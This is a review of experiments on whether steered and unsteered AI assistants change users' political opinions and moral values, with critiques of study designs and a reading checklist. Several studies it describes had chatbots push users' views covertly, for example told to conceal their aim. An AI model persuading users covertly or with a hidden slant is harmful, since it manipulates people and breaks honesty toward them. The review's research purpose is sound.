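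The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 recruits (35%) for connection errors, unfinished surveys or fewer than six exchanges. The chatbot people were assigned can affect whether they finish the survey or reach six exchanges. If people who disliked the Increase chatbot's arguments left after three messages, those who remained would be more open to it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against exclusions of this kind because they undo the balance that random assignment creates. It is safer to analyse everyone in their assigned group and to ask people who quit early for a final rating.

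The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The statistical tests cover 338 people, not 336, and the model is listed as gpt-4-turbo in one place and gpt-4o in another. Neither changes the main result, which is that a chatbot told to argue for more defence spending raised preferences by about 0.4 points on an eight-point scale compared with a neutral chatbot.

### How to test for backfire

Wise and colleagues also report that many people moved away from the side their chatbot argued for. Backfire is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. A conservative who goes from 6 to 7 after talking to the Decrease chatbot may be reacting against it, or may have given a slightly different answer for no particular reason.

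Guess and Coppock's solution is to compare averages. Among people who already disagreed with a message, the researcher compares those who received it with a control group. If the average effect is away from the message, it must have backfired for at least some people, but an average effect toward the message doesn't rule out backfire among a few. In three experiments, including one on gun control with 2,122 Americans soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Guess and Coppock found no backfire in the groups where theory predicted it.

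The same comparison removes most of the evidence for backfire in the defence-spending study.

| Group and chatbot | Moved away from the chatbot's side | Same movement under the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, Decrease | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, Increase | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

Among conservatives, the difference is three people, and the 95% interval runs from 13 percentage points fewer to 30 more. Wise and colleagues count the 12 as backfire. They report none among the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, although 9 of those 35 also raised their preference.

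For liberals, the paper gives a much higher figure, 32 of 62, but those 32 kept the same rating, which isn't backfire. Another 23 of the 62 (37%) moved towards more spending, compared with 13% under the neutral chatbot, so the Increase chatbot seems to have persuaded a good number of the people who were supposed to react against it.

Rating scales can also hide backfire. Many liberals had already chosen the lowest rating and couldn't go lower, although this was presumably about as common in the neutral group. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used measures with more room at the extremes and had a language model argue against the positions participants cared about most. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were hostile and insulting. In the last experiment, a harsh argument made attitudes more extreme than a placebo text did, but a civil one didn't. Reinero and colleagues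 found that mismatched climate messages backfired among moderates and conservatives, so backfire is still worth testing for, but a polite chatbot is unlikely to cause a large effect.

Measuring an outcome with a single question makes false alarms more likely, because answers to any one question vary by chance. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier backfire result. The researchers used several questions for each outcome and asked them before, straight after and a week later. They noted that earlier work had linked single questions to reports of backfire.

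### A checklist for reading a study

- Read the instructions given to each chatbot. If only the framed ones had orders to persuade, the study can't separate framing from arguing.
- Check that the frames appeal to different values and that the chatbots take the same side.
- Look for a count of the facts in each group's conversations, and for questions about what participants believed afterwards.
- Find out what the control group did. A neutral chat, an unrelated chat and a page of text answer different questions.
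- Look at the difference between groups, with its interval. A significant change in one group and not in another doesn't show that the two differ.
- Divide 15.7 by the square of the effect you would care about, and compare the answer with the size of the groups.
- Count the people who dropped out of each group, and check whether the rule for excluding them depended on anything that happened during the chat.
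- See whether the researchers measured weights as well as attitudes, and whether they asked again weeks later or recorded any action.
- Where a study reports backfire, find the share of similar people who moved the same way in the control group. Don't count people who stayed put.

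## Results when an assistant is told to favour a side or a value

In experiments with steered assistants, people nearly always move towards whatever the assistant favours. Compared with a control group, the effects range from about a quarter of a standard deviation for a slanted search summary to about three quarters after a long series of moral discussions. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the value an assistant stresses, because the assistants usually also took a side or supplied different facts, as in the defence-spending study by Wise and colleagues.

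### Partisan assistants and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the US and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. To make the partisan versions, they attached a political identity to every message the model received, and on particular topics they also told it which way to lean. Participants knew only that they would be talking to an AI. To check the versions' leanings, the researchers gave each one a political questionnaire. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

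One task used topics that most people know little about, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act, a US wildlife law from 1900. Participants gave an opinion, exchanged at least three messages with the assistant, and gave their opinion again. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats became more supportive after talking to the conservative assistant and less supportive after the liberal one, compared with Democrats who used the neutral version. The regression coefficient for Democrats with the conservative assistant was 0.98, which on the usual logistic scale means that their odds of a larger move in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high. The conservative assistant had no clear effect on Republicans, probably because many of them already agreed with it.

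On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative assistant lowered support in both parties, while the liberal assistant had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral assistant moved both parties towards the liberal position, which left little room for the liberal assistant to move them further.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the assistant and then submitted a final version. People whose assistant leaned towards the other party changed their split the most.

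| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative assistant | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal assistant | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it. Four of the eight differ significantly from the change under the neutral assistant. Across all 16 combinations of party, assistant and budget area, 12 do. The researchers measured everything in one session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

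Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The three assistants used roughly the same persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority. But the conservative assistant wrote more about security, with phrases such as "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one wrote more about fairness and equality.

The study doesn't show whether these frames changed the budgets, because it had no assistant that took a side without using the matching frame, or used the frame without taking the side. An assistant that favours spending on the police will naturally bring up safety, and one that favours welfare will bring up fairness, because those are the usual reasons for spending the money. An assistant that argued for welfare on grounds of public safety would have helped to show whether the choice of frame mattered.

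### Assistants that reason from a moral principle

Moral principles are closer to values than party positions are. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two assistants from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

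In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the assistants and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. The researchers scored each person on both principles with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both principles reject the act. The scores are

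U = share of acts rejected where the principles agree − share rejected where they conflict

D = share of acts rejected where they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that are wrong under both principles, and five of the ten on which the principles conflict, has a utilitarian score (U) of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their deontological score (D) is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

Each assistant raised people's scores for its own principle. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The paper's abstract calls this "only slight decay", although the deontological gap had shrunk by about 40%.

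People gave their final answers to the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered a verdict without applying the principle to anything new. They also exchanged about 50 messages each with the assistant, far more than most users would on a moral question. Of the original 160 participants, 34 didn't complete all three rounds.

The second experiment tested whether the change carries over to other questions. It had 274 Americans judge the dilemmas alone or with one of the assistants, then rate 11 policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The assistants' task was to discuss only the dilemmas. Compared with judging alone, using the deontological assistant raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. Using the utilitarian assistant raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and left deontological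 scores about the same.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deontological assistant also made people less favourable to the policies, both left-wing and right-wing. They base this on a mediation analysis, which multiplies the assistant's effect on the deontological score by the association between that score and support for a policy. This indirect effect was −0.52 on a seven-point scale for abortion rights. For voting intentions, it was negative and significant for all 11 policies. The utilitarian assistant had no significant indirect effect for any policy.

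The second half of that multiplication is the weak point, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the scores. Religious people, for example, may have high deontological scores and also oppose abortion for other reasons, and the analysis would then overstate the assistant's influence. Comparing average support between the groups would provide better evidence. The survey also presented every policy as new. Lyu and colleagues think people became more reluctant to endorse a change that might violate a moral rule, so the same people might have defended some of these policies had they already been law.

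### Moral ratings and regression to the mean

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used instructions that closely resemble emphasis framing. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

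The chatbot tried to lower a participant's first rating if it was above 5, by stressing mitigating factors such as pressure on the person being judged or harm that could be undone, and to raise it if it was below 5, by stressing foreseeable harm or the duties of that person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot also had instructions to conceal its aim.

| Average rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
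|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tried to raise it (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot tried to lower it (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effect appears to last for two weeks and even to grow. But regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern without any persuasion. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus some chance, such as their mood or how they read the sentence. Very high ratings tend to include some upward chance, so they tend to fall when the person answers again, and very low ratings tend to rise. The expected second rating is

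average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the correlation between ratings of the same act on two occasions. Suppose the average is 5.5 and r is 0.75. A first rating of 7.5 would then become 7.0 on average, and a first rating of 3.2 would become about 3.8. With these invented numbers, regression alone would account for the whole immediate drop in the high ratings and about half of the rise in the low ones. The chatbot always pushed in the direction in which regression would have moved the ratings anyway.

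The average change for the unrelated chats can't rule out regression to the mean, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones can cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split those ratings into ones that started above 5 and ones below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, while ratings of the acts people had discussed did. The immediate effect therefore seems to be more than regression, though the evidence for the downward push is weak (p = 0.045).

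Teng and colleagues' answer is less convincing for the two-week effect. Between the chat and the follow-up, the high ratings in the comparison group fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, which they take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the comparison ratings were falling towards the level the chatbot's ratings had already reached, they needed to test whether the discussed acts ended up further from their starting ratings than similar acts that people hadn't discussed. They don't report that test. People can probably remember a rating for five minutes but not for two weeks, so regression would show up mainly at the follow-up and could make the chatbot's effect seem to grow.

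Choosing the direction at random for every act would have solved the problem. A comparison chat about the act would also have been better than one about pets, because thinking about an act for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating whatever the chatbot stresses.

### Writing assistants and search summaries

An assistant can influence people just by suggesting text as they write. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write a short essay on whether social media is good for society, while a model trained to favour one side suggested how to continue their sentences. Fisher and colleagues report that the suggestions changed the opinions people expressed by about half a standard deviation compared with a control group, but they describe the evidence on such suggestions as mixed.

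A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, also tested whether a warning helps. Teng and colleagues report that attitudes in that study shifted even among people explicitly warned beforehand that the assistant was biased.

Noticing the bias unaided didn't seem to help either. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people with a partisan assistant recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that these people were less affected. This is weaker evidence than a randomised test of warnings, because people judged the bias after the conversation, and those the assistant had persuaded may have been less likely to see any. Still, a label such as "this assistant may be biased" is probably poor protection, because users still wouldn't know which considerations are missing or how far to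 discount the ones they read.

Slanted search summaries can change attitudes too. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary.

| Difference from no summary, in standard deviations | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
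|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Summaries of harms and summaries of benefits didn't differ significantly in their effect on any of the three measures, although harms seem more persuasive in the table. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, though it made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. The summary of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI, which fits older research on framing.

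The comparison page had no AI summary, so the effects include whatever people learned from reading one. The summaries stressed health benefits and harms rather than values such as liberty or fairness.

### Whether appeals to values do the persuading

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the type of appeal while keeping the side the same, in a study of 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. Another was to use moral reframing by linking the model's position to the user's own moral values, and another was to rely on facts and evidence.

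The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and the information prompt by 10.6. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Because prompts were assigned at random, this is good evidence that telling these models to use moral reframing made them less persuasive than leaving the method open. In the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinion remained a month later, but this figure isn't specific to moral reframing.

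Moral reframing may have done worse because it displaced facts, so the result doesn't show that moral appeals are useless. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others, and more claims went with more persuasion in this study. The models may also have misjudged what users cared about, but knowing users better would probably not have helped much. Giving models personal information, such as users' own explanations of their views, added only 0.43 points on average.

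Extra facts didn't necessarily leave users better informed. Under the information prompt, 62% of claims by the same version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt on newer models and found no overall gain in persuasion. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, the assistants raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and a human-made persuasive video raised it by 14.

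In the second experiment, the information prompt moved opinion on the fees by 16 points and a plain instruction to persuade moved it by 18. On the minimum wage, both moved it by 14. These figures are averages, and the results varied by model. The information prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. The prompts differed in more than their emphasis on facts, since the information prompt also told the model to conceal its aim and prefer logic to emotional appeals, while the plain one asked for concise answers.

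Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies to see what the more persuasive ones had in common. They then calculated how much movement towards the assistant's side, on a five-point opinion scale, was associated with each additional rating point.

| Strategy | Change in opinion per rating point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | +0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
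| Rapport and affirmation | +0.121 | 0.082 to 0.159 |
| Appeals to morals and values | +0.043 | 0.013 to 0.073 |
| Named sources and numbers | +0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Arguing against the user | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

The coefficient for morals and values is positive but small. The four-point difference between a conversation with no moral appeals and one with the highest rating corresponds to about 0.17 on the opinion scale, compared with an average effect of about 0.5 for a whole conversation. When the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, the coefficient rose slightly, to 0.056.

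These figures are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the strategies. An assistant adapts to the user, so a user's openness can lead to a strategy as well as result from it. In one conversation, the assistant wrote "glad we're on the same page" before it urged the user to contact their representatives. The user had apparently been persuaded already, so the call to action was partly a result of agreement. Similarly, a user who brings up fairness may prompt more moral appeals and also be easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues also analysed each strategy separately, so the coefficient for moral appeals may include the effect of whatever tends to accompany them.

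Errors in the ratings probably bias the coefficient in the other direction, because random errors in a rating usually make its coefficient too small. A research assistant who checked 100 conversations agreed only moderately with GPT-5.2 on moral appeals (a weighted kappa of 0.58). The rating also doesn't record which value an AI assistant appealed to.

The random assignment of prompts doesn't establish whether the coefficient is causal. Conversations with the plain prompt scored about 0.7 points higher on moral appeals than those with the information prompt. If the coefficient were entirely causal, that difference would change opinion by 0.7 × 0.043, or 0.03 points on the five-point scale, which is too small to detect even in this experiment.

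### How much is due to the value

None of these studies changed the value while keeping both the side and the facts the same.

| Study | Compared with | Last measured | What differed besides the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Neutral assistant | Same session | The side, and probably the facts |
| Lyu and colleagues | The other assistant, or judging alone | Two weeks | The answer to each dilemma |
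| Teng and colleagues | Unrelated chat | Two weeks | The direction of the push and the topic of the chat |
| Xu and colleagues | No summary | Same session | The side and the facts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Basic prompt | One month | The number of facts |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversations with fewer moral appeals | Same session | Anything that prompts moral appeals, including the user's openness |

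There is strong evidence that steered assistants can persuade people, including large randomised experiments on hundreds of issues, and people now use more capable models than the ones in these studies. When an assistant is already arguing for a side, the value itself probably adds little. In the best randomised test, instructing models to appeal to users' values made them less persuasive, and the correlation in Chen and colleagues' data would imply only a modest effect even if it were entirely causal.

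Lyu and colleagues' policy result is the main reason to think that a value could matter more than this. If discussing dilemmas from the standpoint of a moral principle changes opinions on abortion and gun laws, an assistant could influence political views without mentioning politics. The result depends on the mediation analysis, so it needs a replication in which average policy support is compared between the groups and measured again some weeks later.

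## Results when an assistant is given no side to favour

Experiments with unsteered assistants, the kind most people use, have had mixed results. Researchers have variously reported a small shift in political opinion, no detectable shift, and a shift in values that faded by the next task. The effects on opinion are so small that whether a study finds one can depend on a detail of its design, such as the comparison group or the answer scale.

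### History summaries by GPT-4o

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories of ethnic minorities. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the two slanted versions, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

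| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. But when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points.

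An overall effect is an average of the effects within the groups, so it can't be real if every group's effect is zero. The most likely explanation is that the groups were too small to detect the effect. If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, each had about 480, and a difference of 0.14 is close to the smallest that could be significant. Within one ideological group there would be roughly 160 readers per version, and a true effect of 0.14 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. The other possibility is that slightly more liberals got the default version by chance, which would raise its average without anyone having changed their mind. A Bayesian analysis by Shu and colleagues found moderate support for no effect within the groups, so the evidence for a default effect is weak.

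The study also had no group that read nothing, and it didn't ask for opinions beforehand, so it can't show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. The summaries could also differ in which true facts they included, so some of the effect may come from information. The lean doesn't seem limited to these two events, since GPT-4o's default summaries of anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots also tended towards a liberal framing, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

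### Three-minute conversations about policy

The best evidence that unsteered assistants don't change opinions comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The August 2026 version covers 1,523 US adults, who each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, for a total of 6,072 observations. For each proposal, participants either were asked immediately whether they supported or opposed it, or first had three minutes to talk to a model about it.

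The researchers had already asked 43 models political survey questions. For each topic, they picked some of the most conservative-leaning and some of the most liberal-leaning models. In the steered conversations, they told the model to argue its side. In the unsteered ones, they told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally. They instructed another model to present both sides.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't, so 50% support means odds of 1 and 60% means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In the table, the outcome is the conservative answer, and the baseline is people who had no conversation or a balanced one.

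| Instruction | Conservative-leaning model against baseline | Liberal-leaning model against baseline | Conservative-leaning against liberal-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.17) |
| Argue its side (steered) | 2.16 | 0.65 | about 3.3 |

A ratio above 1 in the last column means people moved towards whichever side their model leaned. Unsteered models had no detectable effect, while steered models had a large effect, 10.6 percentage points more.

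An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove there is no effect, because a small study can miss a large one. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore decided in advance on the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 for each kind of model. If conservative-leaning models raised the odds of a conservative answer by that factor and liberal-leaning models lowered them by the same factor, the ratio between the two would be 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. The interval's upper limit is 1.17, so the data rule out an effect that large.

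That threshold is fairly high. The paper reports most results as both odds ratios and percentage points, and by the same conversion an odds ratio of 1.56 is about 4 points. The campaign advertisements that Aldahoul and colleagues cite for comparison changed vote choice by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. The interval is more useful than the threshold because it shows a range from nearly 2 points away from the model's side to about 1.4 points towards it. An unsteered conversation could still have as much effect as an advertisement in a presidential race, which moved votes by 0.8 points in one of those studies.

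The researchers recruited people in waves of 500 and had planned for up to 2,000. After each wave, their rule was to stop for futility if the data so far implied less than a 20% chance that the full sample would produce a significant result for unsteered models. They stopped at 1,500 people, when that chance was practically zero if the trend continued. Stopping for futility doesn't make false alarms more likely, unlike stopping as soon as a result looks positive, which allows several opportunities for one to occur by chance. Stopping early did leave a somewhat wider interval than 2,000 people would have given.

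The unsteered models may hardly have leaned at all, which weakens the test. Only 50% of unsteered conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the survey, against 60% of steered ones. If every conversation ended on one side or the other, chance alone would give 50%. The null result is then better evidence that these models showed little of their measured lean in conversation than that users resist a lean they encounter. Exposure was also limited. In 391 cases the participant wrote nothing during the three minutes, although excluding these cases changes the odds ratio only to 1.02.

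### How models answer real political questions

Aldahoul and colleagues also checked whether models lean politically when they answer real users' questions. An AI classifier marked 3.5% of 42,300 conversations between US users and ChatGPT as political. The researchers took 1,019 short conversations from this group and put the user's question to five newer models. Three AI judges then labelled the five new answers and ChatGPT's original as conservative, liberal or neutral. All three judges gave valid labels for 883 questions.

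Most answers in each set were neutral, ranging from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for the original ChatGPT answers. All six sets contained more liberal answers than conservative ones. The gap was 6 percentage points for the original answers, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3. Grok 4.1 Fast had a gap of only 7 points, but 20% of its answers were liberal and 13% were conservative, the highest conservative share of any model.

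The direction of the lean is more certain than its size. The judges agreed weakly, with an average kappa of 0.38, and all three gave the same label to between 52% and 64% of a model's answers. Kappa tends to be low when one label is much more common than the others, as "neutral" was here. Random disagreement would also tend to hide differences between models rather than create them. A bias shared by the judges is more worrying. The paper describes the judges as from companies that supplied none of the answering models, but Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a model, and the third judge came from OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. The judges also saw all six answers side by side, so they could notice differences that a user with one answer would miss.

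### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues measured values instead of opinions. They asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, including one about a job offer in another city. After each piece, participants rated how much 19 short descriptions of a person sounded like them. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner", advocate no values and recommend nothing.

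The main outcome was a personal-focus score, the average rating for values with a personal focus minus the average for those with a social focus. Each chatbot's effect was the change in its users' scores minus the change among the people who read the text. After the conversation, the effect was 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). Nearly all of the effect came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, and people didn't report caring much less about others.

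By the next task, which everyone did without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08. About a third of that narrowing came from the comparison group, whose score kept rising. With 50 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.2 points. The next task also involved a different dilemma, so people may have stopped thinking about the earlier considerations because the subject had changed. Someone who went back to the job offer an hour later might still have given ambition more weight.

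Something other than the chatbots' emphasis may have caused the shift. The second task took chatbot users between 12.4 and 13.7 minutes, compared with 9.1 for people who read the fixed text, and the extra thinking time could have shifted values on its own. The fixed text only restated what was in the dilemma, whereas a chatbot could bring up new considerations. The three chatbots moved people in the same direction, which could reflect a shared lean, but they also had the same instructions, opening question and dilemmas.

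It is also unclear whether the shift affected anyone's advice. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option the advice favoured.

### Why the studies disagree

Two other experiments with unsteered assistants help test the possible explanations. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had UK adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A comparison group only recorded their own views. Among the 616 participants, those whose GPT-4o had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to the comparison group (p = 0.011). GPT-4o moved people about as far the other way (0.38 points) when told to maintain that feminism had gone too far.

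In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models about one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. A control group chatted about travel. The policy conversations changed opinions more than the travel chats. The average shift on each proposal tended to go the same way as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with each other and question experts.

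Rahman and colleagues also cite the defence-spending study by Wise and colleagues as evidence that a neutral chatbot can move preferences, but that study had no comparison group without a policy conversation.

| Study | Unsteered assistant compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia | Opinions, 5-point scale | 0.14 standard deviations more liberal |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | No conversation or a balanced one | Support or oppose | No detectable effect |
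| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed AI-written text | Value ratings | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mostly gone by the next task |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Recording one's own views | One question, 11-point scale | 0.37 points |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Chat about travel | Opinions, 0–10 scale | More change than in the control group, in directions that varied by proposal |

Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise estimates. Shu and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which a standard conversion turns into an odds ratio of about 1.29. That is above Aldahoul and colleagues' intervals for both kinds of unsteered model. But with groups of about 480, the effect Shu and colleagues measured could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27. A true effect between 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations would fit both studies.

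Whether people read a message or had a conversation doesn't explain the pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations with steered models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message. If the same were true of unsteered models, Aldahoul and colleagues should have found a larger effect than Shu and colleagues, but they found a smaller one. The length of the conversation fits better. The three studies with conversations of around ten minutes all found some change, and the one with three-minute conversations didn't. Nobody has randomly varied the length, so this explanation is tentative.

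Shu and colleagues' result depends heavily on the comparison with Wikipedia, which has a framing of its own. The choice of comparison can't explain why Frantzi and colleagues found an effect and Aldahoul and colleagues didn't, since both studies compared having a conversation with having none.

A support-or-oppose question misses any change that doesn't cross the middle. Someone who goes from 9 to 8 on the feminism scale would give the same yes-or-no answer both times. This probably matters, because Frantzi and colleagues found that unsteered GPT-4o had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it, many of whom start far from the middle. Frantzi and colleagues also asked the same question before and after, and the two answers correlated at 0.94 in the comparison group. Adjusting for the first answer therefore cuts the number of people needed by almost nine-tenths. Aldahoul and colleagues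 adjusted for party and ideology but had no earlier answer on the proposal itself.

Their measure could also miss changes that have no consistent political direction. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinion moved in different directions on different proposals, and that the six models had similar effects. A conversation that made people more supportive of one liberal proposal and less supportive of another would leave the average unchanged.

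**Familiarity with the topic.** Few Americans have firm views on the Third World Liberation Front, which ran the 1968 student campaign, while most have heard the arguments about gun control. This difference fits the older framing research. Hewitt and colleagues' participants also changed their answers more on rules for chatbots (by 1.30 points on average) than on national political issues (0.94). These figures count movement in either direction and include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer twice. Feminism is the exception, because nearly everyone has heard of it and opinions still moved.

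Both studies that found a leftward shift used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired and which was among the most liberal models in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey comparison. A newer model with less of a lean might not cause this shift, though Rahman and colleagues found the largest effect of all using 2026 models. Repeating Shu and colleagues' experiment with a current model would be inexpensive and would do much to show whether the shift persists.

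Nobody has measured both values and policy stance in the same unsteered conversation. In the weighting model, a person can give achievement more weight without changing their mind about taxes if they think achievement favours neither side. The value questionnaire also came straight after a dilemma between personal ambition and duty to others, when a shift should be easiest to see. The results of Rahman and colleagues and of Aldahoul and colleagues could therefore both be right.

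The short conversations, the yes-or-no question and the models' weak lean probably explain most of Aldahoul and colleagues' null result. The result is still good evidence that a brief chat with an ordinary assistant rarely makes people switch sides on a familiar issue.

### Whether small effects add up

People often argue that small effects accumulate. Someone may consult the same assistant for years, and Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that repeated use could renew or compound a small shift in opinion. They leave the question open because they measured opinions only once, straight after the conversation.

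For accumulation within one person, the assistant has to lean the same way each time, the person has to keep returning to the same issue, and some of the effect has to survive until the next conversation. If each conversation adds an effect e, and a share r of the total remains by the next one, the total rises towards a ceiling:

ceiling = e ÷ (1 − r)

The best available figure for r, the share of the effect on opinion that remains after a month, is roughly 40% and comes from steered models. Suppose that the effects of unsteered models fade at the same steady rate and that one conversation moves an opinion by 1 point out of 100.

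| One conversation on the issue every | Share left by the next one | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 97% | 34 points |
| Week | 81% | 5.3 points |
| Month | 40% | 1.7 points |
| Three months | 6% | 1.1 points |

So the argument depends mostly on how often people return to an issue. Of the ChatGPT conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues used, 3.5% were political. At that rate, a person who has 20 conversations a week would have about 36 political ones a year, across all issues. Perhaps four would be about gun control, which is the bottom row of the table. People who discuss a single cause with an assistant every day are an exception, but they usually have firm opinions already.

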